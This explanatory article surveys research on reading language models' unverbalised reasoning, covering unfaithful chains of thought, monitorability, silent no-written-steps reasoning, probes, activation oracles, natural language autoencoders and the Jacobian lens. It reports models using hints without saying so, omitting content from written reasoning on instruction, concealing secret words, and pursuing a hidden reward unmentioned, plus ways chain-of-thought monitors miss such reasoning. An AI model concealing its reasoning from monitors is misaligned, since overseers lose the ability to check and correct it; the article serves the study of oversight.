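# Reading a language model's unverbalised reasoning, and what counts as evidence that a machine understands

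## Hidden computation and written reasoning

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text one small piece at a time. It performs billions of arithmetic operations to answer a question. Many current models also write out some working before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone can read a chain of thought, but it may not include everything that shaped the answer. Unverbalised reasoning is computation that affects what a model does but appears nowhere in the text it writes.

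This hidden part raises two questions. The first, legibility, is whether people can put it into a form they can read and check. This is mostly studied in interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the insides of neural networks. The second, understanding, is whether a readable internal state would show that the model understands any of what it writes about. That question has a longer history, much of it in philosophy, and the people who argue about it disagree even on what would count as an answer.

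### How a model computes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model brings in information from earlier positions in the text, does further arithmetic and adds the result to the existing list. If hₗ is the list at some position after layer l, then hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ₊₁, where uₗ₊₁ is what the next layer adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

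A language model's working is all in its activations, which are lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader.

A language model can use a reasoning step that it doesn't write down. In a 2025 experiment, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model wrote "Austin" without mentioning Texas, but a component associated with Texas became active inside it before it answered. When the researchers suppressed that component and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the unwritten step affected the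 answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the experiment as an example of good method.

If the model had written "Texas" first, the computation would have run differently. Each token gets a single pass through the model's layers, which limits the number of sequential steps in that pass. A written word becomes input to the next pass, which can start from it. This is why a chain of thought helps with hard problems, and it is also the main reason to expect its text to be related to the real computation.

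### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one property from a model's activations. To detect whether a sentence is in French, for example, the researcher collects activations h from thousands of sentences and labels each sentence French or not. The researcher then fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the French sentences and near 0 for the rest, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. Probes also can't reveal properties that nobody thought to look for.

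Sparse autoencoders can find directions without a researcher first choosing a property to look for. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. A sparse autoencoder's code has many units, and training penalises the network for using more than a few of them at once. The network learns to rebuild each activation as a short sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the amounts a are zero and each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations. The code needs many units because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number takes part in many of them. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. To label a direction, a person or another model looks at the passages that activate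 it most strongly and writes down what they share. Šekrst and Geld stress that training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so nothing in it makes the directions readable, and that a label can pass the usual tests even if it describes something that only accompanies what the direction tracks.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal state while the model is running and record what happens to the output. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation, and patching replaces the activation with one from a different run. The swap of Texas for California was an intervention, and it was a real test because the model would have kept answering "Austin" if the component had nothing to do with the US state in question. According to Šekrst and Geld, tracing the path for each prompt took a great deal of human effort and required a second network trained to imitate the original model, although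 the answer "Sacramento" came from the original. Much of the interest in verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, comes from the hope of avoiding that work.

### What a chain of thought can leave out

Studying a model's hidden computation is worthwhile even when the model writes out its reasoning, because the written reasoning may not be faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives each state the role that the state really plays in producing the output, and a chain of thought can be sensible, relevant and correct without meeting that standard. The model produces a chain of thought token by token, like any other text. Training usually rewards a correct final answer, and that reward does not depend on whether the written reasoning matches the activations behind it.

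The usual test is to add a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are old by now, and the percentages should not be assumed to hold for current ones. The result does show that a model can use a hint and write a full page of working without mentioning it.

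Later that year, Guan, Wang and colleagues included this kind of test in a larger set in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model, the monitor, tries to predict some property of the first model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these evaluations and gives the monitor the chain of thought and the task's context, but not the final answer. In some, the monitor must detect an outside influence, such as a planted answer or a suggestion that pushes the model towards a wrong moral judgement. In others, it must identify the theorems that the model applied. The written text does carry information, since Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. This fits with *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour but warned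 that the method misses some cases and may not last.

How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (the steps it took to get there). In a hint experiment, a model may write a derivation that is valid at every step without revealing that the planted hint determined its conclusion.

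### Reasoning without written steps

A model that can do more without writing can also omit more from what it writes. This ability grew quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before their release. On 2 December, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

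AISI tested models on mathematics problems with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about 6. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, since the model answers at once.

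A separate test from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers 37 sets of tasks, including puzzles, programming and science questions. The testers instructed Astra to give its answer as the first token and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning text. They then estimated its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. They put Astra’s time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. In June, the same project had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

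The estimate of Astra's horizon is uncertain. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets, which provided little information for fitting a curve, and the raw fit gave an implausible two and a half hours. The testers reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. The range for GPT-5.5 is also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, Astra's horizon falls to a minute or two. The plain scores are stronger evidence than the horizons, even though the two models ran under slightly different prompts.

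| Task, answered with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Multi-step lookup is a longer version of the Dallas question, and Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. The gain is large but far from uniform, because Sudoku and KenKen remain hard for Astra.

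The same testers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition problem, and Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but they give the model extra positions in the text at which to compute, and the most likely explanation of the gain is that the model used them. The effect was small or absent on most other tasks, and on one test of strategic reasoning a short count made the results worse. Where the effect does appear, it is a reason for caution about chains of thought in general, because it shows that text before an answer can improve the answer for reasons unrelated to what the text says.

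In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when the base model, the network as it stands after the first long phase of training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The first phase of training is designed to lower perplexity, so silent reasoning improves along with the model's other abilities, without anyone having to aim for it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks all the leading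 laboratories to publish theirs. OpenAI's account of Astra, as reported by Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, is consistent with this explanation. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, but denies that it intended this.

Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes help. For instance, a network that sends its activations through the same layers several times can perform more consecutive steps per token. Press reports attributed a new technique of roughly this kind to Astra, but OpenAI disputes them. In the extreme case, a model would do all its reasoning in its internal state and write none of it down. The experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

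Reasoning silently is a different ability from leaving things out of a written chain of thought. OpenAI measures the second as controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. In March 2026 OpenAI found that controllability was surprisingly low and fell with further training after the first phase. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can raise it. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

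Neither measure shows how often models conceal anything in ordinary use. AISI's models were following explicit instructions, and Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that, across twelve models, the link between controllability and what a monitor could detect changed with the task. The system card OpenAI released with Astra comes closer to describing actual behaviour. It reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

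### Why a readable state would leave understanding open

Legibility is neither enough for understanding nor necessary for it. Even if a researcher could read every step a language model takes between "Dallas" and "Austin", a short computer program that looks up Dallas in one table, gets Texas, and then looks up Texas in a second table would be just as readable. Its owner could check each line, change an entry and watch the answer turn into "Sacramento", but few people would say that the program understands what a capital is. People understood geography long before anyone knew that neurons existed, and nobody can read a person's thought about Texas off the neurons in anything like that detail.

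Reading a model's internal states can still bear on whether it understands. If the path from Dallas to Austin were one memorised link between two words, that would count against understanding on almost any view. If the model also used the same internal state for Texas to answer questions about its borders, its governor and the drive to Oklahoma, that would be evidence of understanding for someone who thinks understanding consists in connected knowledge. Someone who thinks it requires contact with the world beyond text, or conscious experience, could accept all of this and remain unpersuaded. A more accurate reading of the activations would not settle their disagreement, which is about what understanding is.

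## The case for translating activations into words

Some interpretability researchers think the most useful way to read an activation is to have a language model describe it in ordinary sentences. A language model already turns activations into text whenever it writes. If it could also describe an activation, people could read the description without first choosing a property to look for, as a probe requires, or labelling features, as a sparse autoencoder requires.

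Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the best-known method for translating activations into words, states that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that the method turns them into text anyone can read. The technical paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published the same day, presents the descriptions more cautiously, as a quick source of hypotheses about what a model is doing that researchers should then check by slower methods.

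### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The early methods needed no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one text, the source prompt, and copies the activation at a chosen word and layer. It then runs the model on a second text, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X". The copied activation replaces the one at X at a chosen layer, and the model then writes its answer. Nothing else from the source prompt is present in the second run, so any information specific to that prompt must have come through the copied activation. The remaining layers can still add general knowledge, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues say only that the model can decode the information from the activation, not that the activation stores all of it.

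In one example, the researchers took the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe each one. The descriptions were first about Great Britain, then about the Great Depression and finally about Alexander. The model apparently starts from the single word "Great" and needs several layers to combine it with the words before it. A probe could have shown at most whether the model had identified the person yet. The method also beat trained probes on six of twelve tests of factual and common-sense knowledge and roughly matched them on five, without needing any training data.

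Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed nearly the same idea at about the same time in *SelfIE*. Their prompt is a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message, and the activation replaces the placeholder. They tested it on a text-based game in which the model had to track the state of various objects. The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of that information, about as much as a probe trained on 100 examples.

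They also noticed that a language model, once it has started a sentence, tends to finish it. If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only Mount Everest, and the rest may be what usually follows those words. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token tᵢ of the description a relevancy score:

score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens, activation) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

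The first term is the token's probability with the activation inserted, and the second is its probability without it. If "tourist" is almost as likely to follow "Mount Everest is a popular" without the activation as with it, its score is close to zero, and a reader should not attribute the word to the activation.

### Training a model to answer questions

Both methods give a model an activation from its middle layers in place of a word, a kind of input it never received in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies this mismatch as a problem that training the verbaliser can address.

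Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model, the verbaliser, on activations paired with questions and answers, much as other researchers train models to answer questions about images. To know the right answers, they supplied the information themselves through instructions to the target model. A language model wrote an instruction, such as one telling an assistant to talk like a pirate, and questions about the assistant's behaviour. The researchers ran the target model with that instruction, recorded its activations, and trained the verbaliser to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations.

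Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made the training much broader. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, from Pan and colleagues;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- prediction of up to 20 tokens that come just before or just after the activations, which needs no labels and so can use any text.

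Karvonen and colleagues call the resulting model an activation oracle. In one test, the target was a model that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle received activations from conversations in which the word did not appear, along with a direct question asking what the word was. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle's training had included no activations from specially trained copies of the model, so this result shows generalisation. Most of its answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle answers even when it has little information, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

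Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train an oracle to answer questions only about facts they already know to be in the activation, and must hope that it generalises to the rest. More question-answering data would not remove this limit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experience with the oracles, and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

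### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to translate activations into words. Nobody has a list of activations with their correct descriptions, so the method scores a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Someone who speaks no French could test a French translation in the same way, by having another person translate it back into English. Several people arrived at this idea separately. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev built a closely related system, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, while the Anthropic team was developing NLAs.

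The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives an activation h from layer l of the target, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbaliser's prompt is a fixed request for four or five short passages describing a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces a special token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.

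The reconstructor is a copy that stops after layer l. It reads the description inside a prompt of its own, and the reconstruction starts from its activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld note that this activation isn't yet the right kind of state, because it comes from a network that has just read a description rather than the original text. A final step therefore multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to produce the rebuilt activation ĥ.

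Training tries to make ĥ close to h. The loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale each activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

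An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that reconstructing activations from the descriptions is no more accurate than always guessing the average activation. The example in the table uses invented numbers and has four activations with two entries each, whereas real activations have thousands. The average activation in the example is (0.6, 0.6).

| Activation h | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
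|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean of the column | | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.07/0.28 = 0.75, which would be a good score for a real NLA. But the third row's reconstruction is worse than the average would have been, and the fourth row's is no better. FVE describes a whole collection of activations, so a high value doesn't guarantee that any particular description captured much.

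#### The warm start

Training from plain copies of the target model was unstable because the verbaliser had never been trained on activations in place of words and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training, the warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting what comes next. One passage breaks off partway through a Korean title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's list includes the need to complete the name as "Joseon Dynasty", the formal style of the chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the next sentences should describe.

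The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the point where the passage breaks off, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude has seen only the text, not the activations, so at this stage the summaries are informed guesses about what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style, short paragraphs that end with a comment on the last token, persists through all the later training.

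#### Joint training

In the main stage, both models train at the same time on new activations, without summaries from Claude. The reconstructor trains by regression, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared error in the activations it reconstructs from the verbaliser's descriptions.

The team trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning because a description consists of separate words and they don't pass the error back through them. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. The reward for each description is −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the descriptions that beat the group's average more likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the settings for Qwen3-8B, a small open model: 256 activations per step, eight descriptions per activation and 500 steps, or about a million descriptions in total.

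A penalty for drifting away from the warm start keeps the text readable. If V₀ is the verbaliser at the beginning of this stage and V is its current version, the verbaliser tries to maximise

E[ −‖h − ĥ‖² − β (log V(z | h) − log V₀(z | h)) ]

where V(z | h) is the probability of writing description z for activation h. The average of the bracketed difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is large when the verbaliser often writes text that its earlier version would have found very unlikely, such as strings of unrelated symbols. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01.

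FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good score does not require a true description

The loss measures how closely the reconstructor's numbers match the original activation, not whether the description is accurate. If the verbaliser wrote "purple purple seven" for every activation about Korean history, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into the right numbers, the loss would be just as low as if the verbaliser had written an accurate English sentence. Chalnev describes the reward as one for saying "something that makes the model land in a similar state", which need not explain what the state means.

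This happened in some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, where the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. Readability therefore comes from Claude's summaries and the KL penalty, neither of which fully protects it. Writing quality declined steadily over training even in the finished NLAs, although tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code.

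A verbaliser could also score well by copying the original text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of that text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A score this high therefore doesn't require any information about how the model interpreted the text. Anthropic's descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it because the passages are longer than the 500 tokens available for a description.

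The method's developers reply that telling the truth may still be an efficient way to earn the reward, because space in the description is limited and a claim unconnected to the activation should do little to help rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was noisy. As training went on, the descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behaviour. Some of these gains were small, such as the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improving from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

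Later work on Qwen3-8B supports the developers' view more strongly but also shows its limits more clearly. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model to judge a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the request, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations contain information that the model doesn't report when asked, and that the verbaliser can put it into words.

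Scores on all the tests rose sharply during the first 100 training steps. After that, the scores on historical period and on the methods behind mathematical answers fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because descriptions have limited room, so details that help the reconstructor push out details that would help a person.

Training can reward accuracy separately. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude check each description against the text and added its score to the reward. When they used this score throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, but mostly by becoming vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps worked better and substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were correct. Claude can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning, so it is unknown how far the improvement extends to those.

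### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

In the best-known demonstration of an NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it begins the second line. Fraser-Taliente's team wanted to know whether an NLA would show the same planning in Opus.

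The activation comes from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The NLA's description mentions a humorous verse about an animal and suggests several endings, most of them with "rabbit" as the last word. It also includes details with no basis in the prompt, such as a line about wearing a white jacket. A reader who looks for the repeated theme will see a plan to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The description alone can't establish that the model has such a plan, because anyone who had seen a carrot and the words "grab it" could easily guess "rabbit" too.

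The researchers therefore used the description to make an intervention:

1. They edited the description so that it fitted another rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They passed both the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, which gave two activations, ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
3. They subtracted one from the other: Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig. Whatever the reconstructor gets wrong in the same way both times cancels out, and what remains is mostly the effect of the edit.
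4. They added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break, and nowhere else: h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖. The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation.

When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

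The edit worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which suggests that the edit disrupted the old plan without always replacing it with a coherent new one. When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, instead of adding a difference, Opus did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain part of the failure on Opus. The plan might also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction might be too inaccurate.

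The experiment shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that affects what the model writes later. However, adding a direction for "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", without changing its plan. A second experiment reduces this worry. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description, changing only "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting direction at a single token of the instructions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind. Making the model more likely to write "penalty" could not explain this result. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, though, and the team could not reproduce it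 through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld object that an NLA can identify a state in this way without explaining it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the descriptions are causally connected to the output, roughly as features from sparse autoencoders sometimes are.

### Why the developers prefer unprompted descriptions

An NLA needs no question from the researcher, which its developers consider its main advantage over an activation oracle. When a model does something strange, investigators often don't know what to ask. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the message pointed clearly to a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone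 had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought of a question that led to the same observation.

They also argue that an unprompted remark is better evidence. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle can answer yes without using the activation. An NLA that mentions Russian was given no such hint. They saw signs of this problem in their own oracles, whose scores changed by as much as 10% when they reworded a question slightly. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found similar problems in the public oracles for Qwen3, whose answers were often too vague to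 test and became confidently wrong when the researchers pressed for specifics.

The argument is convincing for exploration, but it applies less well when the researcher already has a specific question. Chalnev compared his system's descriptions with simple probes on six yes-or-no tasks, and the probes scored higher on all six. On sentence sentiment, the probe scored 88.5% and the descriptions 72.5%. In simple multiplication, a probe read the first digit of a two-digit answer perfectly from activations whose descriptions never gave the correct answer. A description of a few hundred words can't include everything in an activation, and it may omit the detail the researcher needs.

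The two methods may also have more in common than they seem to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned partly trained verbalisers into oracles by training them further on questions and answers. These oracles did better than one that started from plain Opus 4.6. But starting from a model that had only learned to reproduce the preceding tokens from an activation often worked as well and took less compute.

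The developers argue that English can express more concepts than a sparse autoencoder's fixed list of directions. If training produced no direction for a concept, the list lacks that concept, and such gaps are hard to predict. English has a phrase for nearly anything, and people can combine its words in new ways. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds some of this flexibility in NLAs, whose mapping from activations to language shows compositional structure in word-analogy tests. English descriptions are also easy to edit, as in the rabbit example, and another language model can search or summarise thousands of them.

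Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility has drawbacks. Reading a feature takes a simple calculation on the activation, whereas a verbaliser is a whole language model that can draw conclusions the target model never drew. Nobody can trace a phrase in its description back to a particular part of the activation. It might also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe that trigger even when other methods can detect it.

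### What it costs

An NLA needs two large models in addition to the one under study. *NLA Models*, by kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a 27-billion-parameter verbaliser and a 19-billion-parameter reconstructor for Google's Gemma 3. For the larger Llama 3.3, the verbaliser has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion. The reconstructors are smaller because they lack the layers after l.

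For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, joint training raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Llama 3.3, a model more than twice the size, with 90 hours of computing on the somewhat newer H200.

A trained NLA also takes a lot of compute to run. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one activation at every position of a 10,000-token transcript takes some 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about that length, and they rule out describing every token during training. Probes and sparse autoencoders need so much less compute that it might be possible to run them on every token during training. In practice, investigators using an NLA choose which parts of a long transcript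 to read.

Averaging the activations over each stretch of text and describing the average would reduce the number of descriptions. With 16-token stretches, the same transcript would need 625. Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect of averaging depends on what the reader is looking for. A model's secret word in the Taboo game appeared mainly in descriptions from the start of its reply, so averaging diluted it. Signs that a model had made up a fact ran through the whole made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the stretch became longer than the passage. Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA partly on averages, which improved its results on long stretches.

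Developers often adjust their models, so they could save more by using one NLA for many versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new verbaliser for each adjusted copy would cost more than the audit it was meant for. It applied existing verbalisers, unchanged, to twelve models that had since learned to conceal a secret word, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* likewise found little loss of FVE when the adjustment was light. Neither result shows what happens after the long and varied training that turns a base model into a commercial assistant. Anthropic usually starts its own NLAs from a version of the model that has already had some of that training. It reports that they seem to work on related versions too, though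 it has not studied this carefully.

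## The case that models reason in a small readable workspace

An NLA describes a whole activation in several paragraphs, which takes a lot of compute. Another group at Anthropic tried a much smaller description, a list of single words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use these lists to argue that a language model keeps a small set of internal states that it can report, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of processing that it can't report. If they are right, a reader who wants to follow a model's unverbalised reasoning can ignore most of each activation.

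The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so information competes to enter it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain that people can talk about the workspace's contents because the processors for speech can read them. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the theory's predictions about function and take no position on whether models have experiences. Press coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (6 July 2026), immediately linked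 the finding to the debate about machine consciousness.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A model gets its probabilities for the next token by multiplying its last activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token, and applying a function called softmax to the resulting scores. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

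logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation as the model does before its final step. The reading consists of the highest-scoring words. The logit lens works well in the last layers, but it assumes that a layer halfway through the model uses the same direction for "Mars" as the last layer does. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a question with the unwritten step "Mars" and the answer "red". They could follow both words in the upper layers, but in lower layers the lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

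The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps. On the same question, it gave "red" from about two-fifths of the way through the model, and "Mars" rarely got near the top of the list.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the effect of an activation on later output. Suppose a researcher adds a small change δ to the activation hₗ(t) at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at later ones. At a position t′, the effect is approximately

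Δh_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)] δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which number i in the final activation changes for each unit of change in number j of hₗ(t). The J-lens uses the average of these tables:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

The average covers every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand 128-token passages of ordinary text. For each passage, the researchers run the model forwards, then work backwards from each number in the final activation to find how much every earlier activation affects it. This gives them one matrix per layer, Jₗ, which they can reuse for any text. If Jₗ left every activation unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

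Averaging matters because an activation can affect a word for reasons peculiar to one context. Suppose a small push along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 0 and 1 in three contexts, and a push along another changes it by 4, −3 and −1. The average effect is 1 for the first direction and zero for the second, so only the first is a general disposition to say "spider". The average also includes later positions, so it picks up words that the model may not say for some time. Anthropic describes the target as what Claude "could talk about, if asked". In line with this, the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word through most of the model, but the best at finding known intermediate steps on all six of the team's test sets.

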